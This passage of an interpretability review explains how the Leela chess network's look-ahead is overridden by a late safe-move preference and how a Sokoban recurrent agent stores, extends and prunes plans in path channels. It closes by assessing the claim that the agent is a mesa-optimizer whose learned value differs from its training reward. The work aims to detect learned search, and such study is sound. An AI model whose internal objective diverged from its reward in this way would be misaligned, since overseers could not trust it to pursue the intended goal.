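| The look-ahead entry in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other entries in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The look-ahead entries in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other entry in each of those two heads | 7.5% |

Sandmann and colleagues treat 29.9% and 44.4% as lower bounds, because the information could reach the first move's square by other routes. This is reasonable, since other experiments have found a lot of redundancy in Leela networks. But in more than half of these puzzles, the correct move remained the top choice after both cuts, and simpler preferences for checks and captures may have been enough to rank it first. There is good support for the claim that look-ahead "operates normally" in forgotten puzzles, but the stronger claim that it found the solution has good support only in a sizeable minority of them.

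### The low estimate of winning

The forgotten puzzles also help with the argument about composed problems. In the mate in two, Leela gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning and a 96.0% chance of losing. Once Black has captured on f1, Leela puts the chance of winning at 99.8%. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move it chose. The average estimates follow the same pattern:

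| | Chance of winning, before the move | Chance of winning, after the correct move |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles | 21.6% | 75.6% |
| Solved puzzles | 63.0% | 88.6% |

Sandmann and colleagues explain the low estimates in the forgotten puzzles with a rule from reinforcement learning, the Bellman equation. The value of a position s should equal the average value of the positions that the player's own moves lead to, weighted by the probability π of each move m:

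$V(s) = \sum_m \pi(m \mid s)\, V(s \to m)$

For the forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives an average winning chance of 23.0%, close to Leela's direct estimate of 21.6%. The estimate therefore reflects how Leela is likely to play as well as what the best move would achieve. Suppose one move wins 90% of the time, the others win 5%, and Leela gives the winning move a probability of 40%. Its estimate should be about 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 5% = 39%, even though the winning move is its top choice. So an estimate near 40% in solved problems is weak evidence that Leela isn't looking ahead. The gap between solved and forgotten puzzles is also much wider than the gap between 40% and 30% in the composed problems, which supports Jenner's view that the composed problems were unsuitable.

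However, the estimates also count against a strong reading of Sandmann and colleagues' claim that, in the forgotten puzzles, the network "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it". In the mate in two, the move probabilities and the winning estimate are both what we would expect if Black had no good move. Some part of the network represents the moves of the mating line, but nobody has shown that any part represents the fact that the line wins.

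### A late preference for safe moves

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last attention step, so the last MLP must have displaced it. An MLP processes each square separately, so it can only reweight information that earlier layers have already brought to that square. In the remaining puzzles, the correct move loses first place earlier. In the mate in two, the capture's log odds fall by about 2.8 during layer 13 and another 2.0 during layer 14.

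In forgotten puzzles, Leela usually replaces the correct move with a quieter one. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and Leela plays a move that is neither a check nor a capture in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had learned to prefer safe play, which would help it in most games, where giving up a queen is nearly always a mistake.

To measure such preferences, they used hand-written formulas from an old version of Stockfish that score features such as the safety of each king and the threats each side is making. If a move m changes the score for feature c by Δc(m), and the readout of layer ℓ gives that move a probability π_ℓ(m), the layer's preference for the feature is

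$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c(m)$

For example, if a layer gives 70% probability to a move that improves the player's king safety by 10 points and 30% to a move that worsens it by 20, its preference for king safety is 7 − 6 = +1. In 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent and exposed the enemy king. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

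The team then steered the network against this preference. For each feature and layer, they found the direction in the residual stream that most increases the final preference for the feature, averaged over ordinary positions, and added a multiple of it at every square. The best setting shifted layer 13 against reducing the opponent's threats, by half the typical length of an activation vector, and Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They had chosen this setting on a different set of 10,000 puzzles, where it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.5%. Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Adding random directions had much less effect.

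This shows that making the network less cautious is enough to restore most of the solutions. It is weaker evidence that caution removed them, because aggressive play helps on puzzles whatever the reason Leela fails. The same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier solution to restore.

The team also considered whether steering only makes checks, captures and sacrifices more likely, since 98.3% of the forgotten solutions begin with one. They measured how closely each of Stockfish's features tracks these types of move. Features that track them more closely tended to steer better, but all four safety features steered better than this relationship predicts, though the player's own king safety did so only slightly.

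Steering at layer 2 worked nearly as well as steering at layer 13. It hardly changed the readouts of the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain for the correct move appeared in the final layer. These results also suggest that steering mostly weakens whatever happens in the final layer, rather than helping the network build a stronger solution.

### Whether training asked for the safe move

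Leela is trained to predict which moves a tree search would explore most, which isn't quite the same as solving puzzles. If the search also favored safe moves, the final layer would be doing what it was trained to do. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the search from Leela's training, with its original settings, on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the readout after layer 13 was closer to the search's distribution of visits than the final output was, by the measure used in training.

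The safe move is therefore a mistake by the standard of Leela's own training. These positions most likely never came up in training, so nothing corrected the mistake. Leela probably learned to prefer safe moves from the much larger number of positions where caution is right.

The last layer does more good than harm overall. Using the readout after layer 13 instead would recover 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles (about 3,800) but lose 23.3% of the solved ones (about 5,500). It would also lower the tournament rating by about 600 points. Researchers have therefore found where much of the override happens, but they have not found a part that does only this and could be removed.

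In a full chess engine, tree search compensates for most of the problem. With its tree search restored, Leela played the correct move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles after examining eight positions and in 99.1% after 2,048. The search succeeds because Leela judges the position correctly once the sacrifice has been played, a correction that is unavailable to a network acting without an outer search.

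### Plans that the network represents but does not follow

These results make it harder to use a located mechanism for prediction. In the mate in two, an inspector watching L12H12 and the target square of the third move would see both point to the queen capture, but Leela would retreat its queen. The probes' 79% accuracy would not help either, because in forgotten puzzles the team had to supply the correct first move, which Leela doesn't choose. An inspector without the solution would have to start from Leela's actual move or try several candidates, and would need a way to tell which represented line the network will follow.

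Jenner guessed, in conversation with Filan, that look-ahead always runs but doesn't always decide the move. The forgotten puzzles fit this guess and add cases in which other preferences override look-ahead even though it was right. Someone who saw only Leela's final moves might also wrongly conclude that it can't find these combinations, when a modest change at layer 13 is enough for it to play most of them.

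Sandmann and colleagues do not explain how the network implements its preference for safety. They intervened on only one network, which rescales the residual stream after each addition, unlike most current language models, so the override could depend on that design or on chess. They acknowledge that Stockfish's formulas are only proxies for whatever the network represents and assess the effects of one move at a time. The formulas therefore count a sacrifice that exposes the king now and wins two moves later as unsafe.

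## Sokoban: the channels that store the plan

Leela computes each chess move in a single pass and carries nothing over to the next. An agent with a memory could form a plan once and follow it for many moves. The best-studied case is a small recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Researchers first used probes to read its future moves, then found that individual channels hold those moves, so the probes are unnecessary. But these channels make up more than half of the network's hidden state, so it is hard to say in what sense the plan has a location.

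### Why Sokoban demands planning

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull. The standard research levels have four boxes and four targets in an 8×8 area.

Because the player can't pull boxes, many mistakes in Sokoban are permanent, whereas the maze-solving mouse could always walk back after a wrong turn. A box in a corner is stuck, and a box against a wall can only slide along it. A push that looks like progress can also ruin a level, for instance when the first box to reach a target blocks the way for the rest.

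Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, which means that an efficient method for solving levels of every size would give efficient methods for all problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory. This result depends on levels being able to grow without limit, so a network might still solve levels on an 8×8 board using many rules of thumb.

### A network with a memory and no planner

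Earlier researchers had built networks whose structure copied a planning method such as tree search. Guez and colleagues wanted to know whether a network could learn to plan without that built-in structure, so they used only standard parts. They called their network the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC).

A ConvLSTM is a convolutional layer that keeps a hidden state, made up of channels, and updates it from the new input and the old state. The DRC(3,3) network has three of these layers and runs through them three times, called ticks, before each move. The last layer's output feeds back into the first layer at the next tick, so the network does nine layers' worth of computation per move. The hidden state persists from one move to the next. After the final tick, a small fully connected network uses the last layer's hidden state to choose an action. Each layer has 32 hidden-state channels, for a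 total of 96.

This is the kind of recurrence for which the essay *Clarifying mesa-optimization* said its doubts about learned search might need another look.

The agent learns from reward alone. In the later replication, it gets +10 for finishing a level, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and −0.1 for every step. In the original work, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels from the basic set, compared with 96% for a large network without memory and 84% for an agent built to simulate future moves. Its success rate fell by only 3.5% when the number of boxes rose from four to seven.

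Guez and colleagues also made two harder sets. The medium set contains levels that a smaller DRC, with its memory wiped at every step, failed to solve in ten attempts. The hard set contains levels that a DRC(3,3) failed to solve in ten attempts.

### Signs of planning in the agent's behaviour

A planner should do better when it has more time to compute. To test this, Guez and colleagues held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so the network kept computing while the board stayed the same. The agent then solved about 5% more of the medium levels. The extra steps did not help a recurrent network without the grid structure.

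In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3), with 1.29 million parameters, and found that six such thinking steps raised its solve rate by 4.7 percentage points. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that solve rates rose from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium levels and from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard ones. Much of the benefit came from acting less hastily. On levels that the network solved only with extra time, it otherwise put the first box on a target about four steps too early.

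The trained agent also delays on its own, sometimes walking in a loop without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most loops start within the first five steps of a level, and six forced thinking steps removed about three quarters of these early loops. When the team replaced a loop with the same number of idle steps, the agent then followed its original route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The loops therefore seem to help mainly by giving the agent extra computation.

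None of this shows what the network computes in the extra time. It would also benefit from waiting if it needed several ticks just to work out which squares a box can safely occupy. Taufeeque and most of the team work at FAR.AI, a research organisation. Its post *Pacing Outside the Box* explains that they hope eventually to detect mesa-optimizers and change their goals or planning procedures. For that they need to find where a network evaluates its plans, and an earlier step is to find where it stores them.

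### Reading future moves with probes

Bush and colleagues trained another DRC(3,3) and asked, for every square of the board, from which direction the agent will next step onto it and in which direction the next box will leave it. The answer to each question is up, down, left, right or never. Together, the answers to the second question trace the routes along which the agent will push the boxes.

The linear probes used the 32 activations at one square in one layer, and predicted the answers much better than probes that used the board. Adding the surrounding 3×3 patch hardly helped the activation probes, although it helped the board probes a great deal. The information about a square's future is therefore stored at that square. But the activation probes worked about equally well in all three layers, so this information is present in every layer.

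To test whether the agent uses this information, the team designed levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. A linear probe has a vector w for each possible answer k, and the team added this vector to the activations g at a square:

$g' = g + w_k$

The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route at every step. They also added a vector for a direction at the start of the long route until the agent or box had passed that point. They made 25 levels of each type and rotated or mirrored them to get 200. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

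| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The experimenters wrote in only the first step of the detour, and the network supplied the rest. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the plan decoded with the probes also changes to the long route. But random vectors often worked about a third of the time, varying widely from one random probe to the next, so disturbing the short route can be enough to send the agent the other way. The strongest result for boxes is in layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked.

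Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave the trained Sokoban agent and the research question to a group of AI research agents without internet access. Chung also co-wrote the original study. On average, the AI agents recovered 8.33 of that study's 11 main findings, doing better on the probe results than on the interventions. This partial re-derivation checks the analysis of one network. The original paper could have been in the language models' training data, though other research systems using some of the same models recovered less than a fifth of the findings.

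### A stricter test on ordinary levels

Bush and colleagues designed their levels so that both routes would work. Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on the hard set, where a changed plan can easily ruin the level. Their probes read 192 activations per square, covering all three layers. The box probe had an F1 score of 86.4% and the agent probe 72.3%, on a measure that penalizes both missed moves and false alarms. The box probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

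The agent tends to loop when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster during loops. When a loop began, the plan that the probe read had an F1 of about 51%, compared with 68% at matching times in other episodes. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during loops, compared with 0.60 otherwise.

For their interventions, the team calculated the smallest change to the activations h that raises a probe's score for a chosen direction to a target value α. If p is the probe's vector for that direction, the new activations are

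$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)$

If the old score was below α, taking the dot product of both sides with p shows that the new score is α. The team also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

On average, a box moved in the chosen direction in 49.3% of cases, and the agent did so in only 7.1%. The better-known figures of 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent are best cases. For these, the team tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious deadlock. Taufeeque and colleagues introduced this measure because the network seemed to refuse pushes that would trap a box. That is reasonable, but three attempts also give more chances to succeed. If each attempt on a box worked independently 49.3% of the time, at least one would work in

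$1 - (1 - 0.493)^3 \approx 87\%$

of cases. The same calculation for the agent gives about 20%. The attempts are not really independent, but the best-case figures are about what three tries would produce, and they should not be read as the chance of getting a particular move.

Taufeeque and colleagues regard these results as strong evidence of a stored plan, but not of search. They could not find a representation of each plan's value, and the benefit of thinking time did not track how much work a standard search algorithm needed to solve the same level. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

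### Path channels

A probe adds up many activations, so it can hide a simpler arrangement. Four members of the same team examined the network's 96 hidden-state channels by hand and found that most had a recognizable meaning. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they describe path channels, which mark the squares from which a box or the agent will later move in a given direction.

Suppose a box has to go down two squares and then right two squares. A "box down" channel is strongly active at the first two squares of the route, and a "box right" channel at the next two. Someone who knows the channels can read the route from their activations, although some channels signal with negative values and many are offset from the board by a square or two.

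| Group | What the channels mark | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which a box will move in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction | 10 |
| Combined | Future moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| **All path channels** | | **59** |
| Next action, local | The next move, at the agent's square | 4 |
| Next action, pooled | The next move, copied across the grid | 4 |
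| Objects | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Unlabelled | No clear pattern | 21 |
| **All other channels** | | **37** |

The object channels resemble the cheese channels of the maze-solver, which never yielded anything like the path channels.

To check the labels, the team predicted each channel's activations from the current board, with and without information about future moves. For the box channels, adding future moves raised the average correlation from 0.21 to 0.66. For the object channels, it was already 0.71 with the board alone. This supports the main division, but the groups are less distinct than the table suggests. Future moves also raised the correlation for the unlabelled channels from 0.16 to 0.40, not far below the 0.48 for the combined path channels. Some of the 21 unlabelled channels may therefore hold part of the plan in a form nobody has recognized.

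Four other networks, trained from different random starting parameters, developed similar channels. An automatic method found 28 to 36 channels for box or agent movement in each. These counts are rough, because on the original network the method reproduced the hand-made labels for such channels with an F1 of only 73.7%.

### Short-term and long-term channels

Several channels often represent the same kind of move, partly because they cover different periods. Short-term channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, while long-term channels are better at predicting moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The team classifies seven of the 20 box channels as long-term.

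The network needs both short-term and long-term channels because two boxes may have to cross the same square. Suppose one box is about to cross it moving right, and another will cross it later moving down. A short-term "right" channel holds the first push, and a long-term "down" channel holds the later one. With only one set of channels, the two directions would compete at that square. Once the first box has passed, the short-term "down" channel becomes active there as well. The plan therefore includes some information about the order of the moves, although no channel stores a move's exact position in the sequence.

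The other reason is speed. A filter in these layers covers 3×3 squares, so each layer can pass information only one square at a time. With similar channels in several layers, a route can grow by several squares before each move.

### Wiping the plan from memory

If the path channels store the plan, erasing their stored values should do more harm than erasing those of the other channels. The team set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute it from the current board and the unaltered channels. This removes the stored information but still lets the channel take part in the current computation.

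Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, and doing it to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also tested a random 37 of the path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. These falls are relative to the intact network's solve rate of 76.6%, so they would leave solve rates of about 32%, 69% and 45%.

Removing the same number of channels does about four times as much damage when they are path channels. The damage also grows roughly in proportion to the number removed, at about one percentage point per channel. If a handful of path channels held nearly the whole plan, we would expect removing a random subset to do either much less or much more damage, depending on whether it included them. The published average can't rule out some differences in importance, but it gives no sign that the plan is concentrated in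 a few channels.

The network still solves about a third of the levels, but it can start planning again from the board at every step, and many levels may need little more than that. The fraction solved therefore doesn't measure how much of the plan is stored elsewhere. Besides the hidden state, each layer has a second memory, the cell state. The solve rate fell by 21% when the team replaced the cell state's contents with average values.

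The 10.5% is also easy to misread, because the experiment shows only which channels need memory, and a channel can be essential without it. The other 37 channels include the eight that carry the next action. The network could not play without those eight, but it can recompute them for every move, so wiping their memory does little harm. The 37 also include an object channel that the team calls very important, because ablating it changed the agent's behaviour in 18 of 20 levels.

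### Editing the stored moves

In a second test, the team edited the channels according to their labels to make the agent take a different action. They tested 10,000 moments from play and counted each as a success if they could make the agent take at least one alternative action, which is similar to the earlier best-case measure.

| What the team edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
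| Local next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Box probe (2024) | 82.5% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Agent probe (2024) | 20.7% |

The box channels did only slightly better than the box probe, and their margins of error (2.1 points for the channels and 2.5 for the probe) overlap. The agent channels did far better than the agent probe. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* explains the difference by noting that a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the future move, and that changing those channels doesn't affect what the agent does.

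The agent channels score lower than the box channels because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test also included times when it was. When the agent is pushing, its route follows from the box's. For example, one "agent down" channel copies a "box down" channel shifted up by one square, where the agent has to stand to push the box down. The local next-action channels then pick out the move at the agent's current square, and the pooled channels pass it to the output.

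The two highest scores are therefore the least informative about plans, because those channels hold a single move and sit just before the output, like the direction channels in the last convolutional layer of the maze-solver. The 86.3% score for the box channels is better evidence, because those channels also hold moves many steps away. But the test measures only the next action, so it does not show how often the agent would follow a complete new route written into the channels. The long-route experiments of Bush and colleagues come closer to testing this, in levels made for the purpose.

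### What it means to locate a plan in 60% of the channels

The 59 path channels are 61% of the total, whereas the cheese channels were 11 of 128 and L12H12 is one of 360 attention heads. The plan is hardly localized, if that means confined to a small part of the network. Counting only the channels that stand for a single direction leaves 30, nearly a third of the total.

The plan is also localized by square, direction and rough period of time. To learn whether a box will leave a certain square to the right, an observer can look at that square in the few channels for that direction and ignore the rest of the grid. In Leela, an observer first has to find the important square, so the Sokoban plan is easier to read even though it takes up much more of its network.

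Researchers can read the agent's moves well in advance and can often change them by changing what the network has stored, so the claim that plan information has a small location is right except about the size. The size may be due more to the task than to how the network organizes its work. This network only plays Sokoban, and most of playing Sokoban is working out where the boxes should go. A network that did many other things might keep a similar plan in a much smaller fraction of its channels.

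It is harder to call the path channels a separable component. A fall in the solve rate could mean that the agent has lost its plan or that it has become worse at everything, and showing the double dissociation that He and colleagues describe would require a second ability that survives. The network also uses these channels both to store the plan and to work on it, since the filters that extend a route run from path channels to path channels. This may be why edits tend not to last. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the agent onto a worse plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

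## Sokoban: how the network builds and revises the plan

The path channels hold the plan. In *Interpreting learned search*, an earlier version of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced through the network's weights how it builds and revises that plan. Path segments grow from both ends of a route, segments that run into walls shrink back, and competing routes suppress each other until one remains. The team regards this as learned search and calls the network a mesa-optimizer. In 2024, much of the same team had concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

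The new evidence comes mainly from kernels, the 3×3 grids of weights through which one channel influences another. Kernels stay the same on every board, so a mechanism visible in them should work on any level, whereas an experiment on activations covers only the levels tested. The team also intervened on the network to check that the kernels do what they appear to do. They relied on inspecting channels and kernels one by one, and report that network pruning, sparse autoencoders and automated circuit discovery did not work well on this network.

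### Growing a path from both ends

The board first passes through the encoder, two convolutional layers before the recurrent ones. The encoder starts short path segments at the boxes, the targets and the agent. It has no nonlinear steps, so the team could merge its weights with the weights that feed its output into the recurrent layers, giving a single set of 9×9 filters. Many of these filters detect whether the agent or a target is a few squares away in a particular direction, so the first segments can already point the right way when a target is close.

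Extension kernels then lengthen the segments. If the "box right" channel is active at a square, a forward kernel activates it at the next square to the right, where the box would land. A backward kernel activates it at the square to the left, where the box may have come from. Other kernels turn the path. For example, an active "box down" square can activate "box right" on the square below it. The weights for going straight are much larger than the weights for turning, so a path tends to run straight until something stops it.

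Segments grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and a route is complete when they meet. If each end advances one square at a time, a gap of 12 squares closes in six rounds, instead of the 12 needed when only one end grows. Bush and colleagues had already used probes to argue that their Sokoban agent plans in both directions. The AI research agents that Du and Chung used to study the same Sokoban agent did not rediscover this.

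The agent's route grows in a similar way. The agent channels copy pushes from the box channels and use their own kernels to find a path from the agent to the box. As the agent carries out the plan, the encoder removes the squares already used, because its response to the agent and boxes in their new positions has the opposite sign to the plan and cancels the move just made.

Building the plan takes time. In one of the team's levels, the segments were 7 to 10 squares long by the first tick of the second step. The network has to keep extending longer routes while the agent is already moving.

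In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found that other recurrent Sokoban agents, which run through their layers only once per move, fill in their plans over several moves. They applied the probes of Bush and colleagues to a two-layer and a four-layer agent, setting the probes so that about 93% of their predicted moves were correct. At first, the probes found more future moves in the four-layer agent. The two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves, and the two performed almost equally well. Agents that carried nothing over from one move to the next did worse, and the largest of them were still improving at 16 layers. A network with a memory can apparently spread its planning over time instead of over layers. But the probes measure only how complete a plan is, so these agents may build their plans by some other mechanism.

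### How a wall undoes a path

The kernels that extend a path can also take it back. This follows from how a recurrent layer computes its hidden state h. The layer first computes several grids of numbers called gates. If we replace the memory carried over in the cell state with an average value μ, then approximately

$h \approx o \cdot \tanh(\mu + i \cdot j)$

where the gates i and o lie between −1 and 1 and j lies between 0 and 1. The approximation leaves out the forget gate, which controls how much of the old cell state survives. Replacing that gate with its average cut the solve rate by only 2.7%, but doing the same to i, j or o left the network unable to solve any level.

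When o changes sign, so does h. Suppose the tanh term is 0.8. On open floor, where o might be 0.9, h is 0.72 and the extension kernel adds a positive amount to the next square of the path. If o is −0.9 at a wall, h is −0.72 and the same kernel subtracts that amount, so the network needs no separate mechanism for pruning.

Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrate this on a 20×20 level. A path growing backwards from the target reaches a junction, where it can continue straight or turn. It continues straight because the weights for that direction are larger, then turns further on and hits a wall. The o gate is strongly negative there. Negative values spread back along the path and weaken it at the junction, until the other branch becomes active and grows towards the box. The network had found a valid route four steps after the team's snapshot of the path at the wall. When the team made the negative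 values near the wall positive, the path did not retreat, and the finished plan went through the wall.

They then tested the mechanism on 512 levels. They looked for moments when part of a plan lost more than half its activation in a single step, just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. If the negative neighbour caused the loss, making it positive should prevent the loss. This worked in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, which is good evidence for the mechanism there, but in only 48.9% of cases in the short-term channels. The team says the second figure is lower because negative values in short-term channels also help routes compete and prevent deadlocks. They expect the figure to rise if such cases are excluded, but they did not test this, so about half of the losses in short-term channels remain unexplained.

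The team calls this backtracking. A conventional backtracking program records the last junction and returns to it, whereas this network's only record of the junction is the weak activation for the direction not taken, which can recover once the activation for the chosen direction fades.

### Two equally good routes

Competition between directions is easiest to see in a level where a box has two equally good routes to its target, down then right or right then down. Both routes are visible in the path channels by the second of the three ticks before the agent's first move, because the encoder has started segments at the box and the target. On the box's square, "box down" and "box right" have similar values.

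Over the next six ticks, the extension kernels lengthen both routes, following their turns, until they reach the target or an obstacle. Meanwhile, the two directions compete wherever they are active on the same square, because each channel reinforces itself and subtracts from the others. By the last tick before the agent's second move, "down" has won on the box's square, so the plan is to go down first.

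A toy version with invented weights shows how quickly this can happen. Let d and r be the activations for down and right on the box's square, and update them by

$d' = 1.5\,d - 0.5\,r, \qquad r' = 1.4\,r - 0.5\,d$

If both start at 0.5, after four rounds d is 0.76 and r is 0.08. They differ only in that down reinforces itself slightly more, as it does in the trained network. The tie therefore breaks toward down because of a fixed bias in the weights, not because any part of the network assigns that route a higher value.

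To test whether the subtraction matters, the team built a level with two equally good paths and set the kernels between "box down" and "box right" to zero. In the intact network, the slightly stronger path took over within a few steps and the other disappeared. Without those kernels, both stayed active, as the mechanism predicts, and the rest of the process still worked. The result concerns only activations in one purpose-built level.

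Only the short-term channels compete in this way, so the long-term channels can store a later push in another direction on the same square. Once the first box has gone, the suppression ends and the long-term value passes into the short-term channel.

The team also examined the kernels of the four other networks that had developed similar path channels. In all four, the channels for each direction reinforce themselves and inhibit those for other directions, so this competition is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. However, this evidence comes from the weights, and the team did not report the full set of interventions on the other networks.

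### Why short routes usually win

The agent loses 0.1 of reward at every step, so shorter routes are better. The network usually chooses them because it finishes planning them sooner, and a complete route's activations grow stronger and suppress those of the alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues found no record of route length in the path channels, where long paths do not have weaker activations than short ones.

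If so, a long route with a head start should beat a short one. The team tested this in a level with a left-hand route of length 13 and a right-hand route of length 7. They wrote both routes into the network's starting hidden state with a few squares missing.

| Squares missing from the long route | Squares missing from the short route | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Long |
| 3 | 2 | Short |

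The long route takes six more pushes, which adds 0.6 in step penalties, but the network chose it when both routes had the same distance left to grow. The team attributes this to straight extension, which carried the long route to the target with a higher activation. When the long route had one more square to cover, the network chose the short one. The choice depended on how soon and how strongly each route connected, not on its total length. This is one level with an artificial starting state, but it separates the effect of connection from that of length, which ordinary play cannot do because both routes would normally start growing at the same time.

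Training probably did little to correct this, because in ordinary levels the first route to connect is usually the shortest, and the agent behaves much as it would if it counted steps. A separate output of the network estimates future reward, and the team thinks it probably counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network measures a plan's length after choosing the plan, or at least outside the process that chooses it.

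### From 10×10 boards to 40×40

The training levels measured 10×10 squares, including the outer walls. If the network has learned a general rule for extending paths, the rule should also work on larger boards. The team tested this on a 40×40 version of the backtracking level. The original network failed because its plan faded and could not grow beyond 10 to 15 squares.

They then strengthened the kernels by multiplying their weights by a constant. It is easy to see why this might help. Suppose each extension passes on 80% of the activation. After 15 squares, only 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%, would be left. With the weights multiplied by 1.2, each extension would pass on 96%, and 54% would be left. A factor of 1.4 would raise the figure to 112% per square, so the signal would grow instead of fading. (The real network's gates are nonlinear, so this is only a rough guide.)

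The modified network's plans reached much further, and it solved the 40×40 level. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but an appendix reports that 1.2 solved the level and 1.4 left the network stuck in a loop. The right figure is probably 1.2, because the appendix is more detailed and 1.2 also solved a series of zigzag levels of up to 25×25 squares. Either figure is a small change to the existing weights, and the network needed no retraining. It had already learned a rule that can build routes far longer than any it met in training.

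Two details limit what the test shows about the extension kernels. The successful version strengthened all the kernels that read the hidden state. Strengthening only those between path channels worked less well, so other channels must help carry the plan over long distances. The network's output stage accepts only 10×10 boards, so the team replaced it with a 135-parameter linear probe that predicts the original network's next action with 77.9% accuracy. Some failures on large boards could come from the probe rather than the plan.

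### Is the search a separable component?

This is the only agent discussed so far in which researchers have found weights that generate, extend and discard candidate paths. Taufeeque and colleagues list four things a search algorithm needs, and the network has something like each.

| Part of a search algorithm | Closest match in the network |
|---|---|
| A representation of states | Path channels, which treat each box separately |
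| A transition model, which gives the result of each move | Extension kernels |
| Heuristics for deciding what to explore | Stronger weights for straight paths, and some unlabelled channels |
| A value function for choosing a plan | Strength of activation in the path channels |

The parts in the right-hand column overlap almost completely. In the path channels, the activation is both the plan and its score, so a path disappears as its score falls. A chess program, by contrast, can keep a line of play stored with a low score. The extension kernels pass both favorable and unfavorable information along a path, so removing them to stop pruning would also stop planning. Each of the three layers has its own copy of the plan and helps extend it.

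Selection is the part of planning that comes closest to being a separate module. Removing the kernels that connect the channels for two directions stopped the network from choosing between plans but not from extending them. However, those channels also store the plan, and the kernels are spread over several layers.

Parts of the process also remain unexplained. Paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of in every direction, but only when the box and target are no more than 10 to 15 squares apart, and the team doesn't know why. Some channels the team could not label seem to matter on harder levels. The team is confident that these channels affect the agent's actions only through the short-term path channels, because several of the short-term channels predict the next action almost perfectly. This is weak evidence, because a channel can predict an action even if other channels also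 affect that action directly.

The biggest gap in this account is how the agent chooses the order in which to move the boxes. The mechanism finds a route for one box at a time, but a good player also has to decide which box to move first and which target to leave until last. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to another and then returns to the first, which saves steps. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain how it decides when to switch. Nobody knows whether the network searches over possible orders as it does over routes.

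### The claim to have found a mesa-optimizer

In the later version of the paper, Taufeeque and colleagues say their work shows conclusively that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They use "agentic" to exclude earlier work which argued that transformers perform a form of regression internally, since that doesn't involve an agent pursuing a goal. They argue that the network plans internally and has a learned value function, which differs from the training reward because it leaves out the step penalty. They consider this difference harmless, but it is the kind of mismatch between mesa-objective and reward that Hubinger and colleagues worried about.

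Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues are less definite elsewhere about whether the network has a value function. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" but say it has only "sort of a value function". In the paper, they write that the activations "bear similarities" to one. The paper's first title referred to "a transition model and value function", but the published title refers only to planning.

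Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires an explicitly represented objective, and it is unclear whether the network has one. The network generates alternative paths and chooses between them, so it searches if discarding blocked paths counts as evaluating them. Its objective is harder to locate. Some channels mark the targets, which gives the search its destinations, but the rule that boxes belong on targets is implicit in the encoder weights that start paths there. The preference for short routes comes from timing and isn't stored anywhere, so researchers had to give the long route a head start to make the network take it.

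The network can be searching even without a stored preference. Breadth-first search, a standard method for finding shortest paths, explores squares in order of distance and stops when it first reaches the target. It doesn't need to compare finished routes, because the order of exploration guarantees that the first one is the shortest. The Sokoban network is similar in this respect, and the evidence better supports calling it a searcher than an optimizer in the strict sense.

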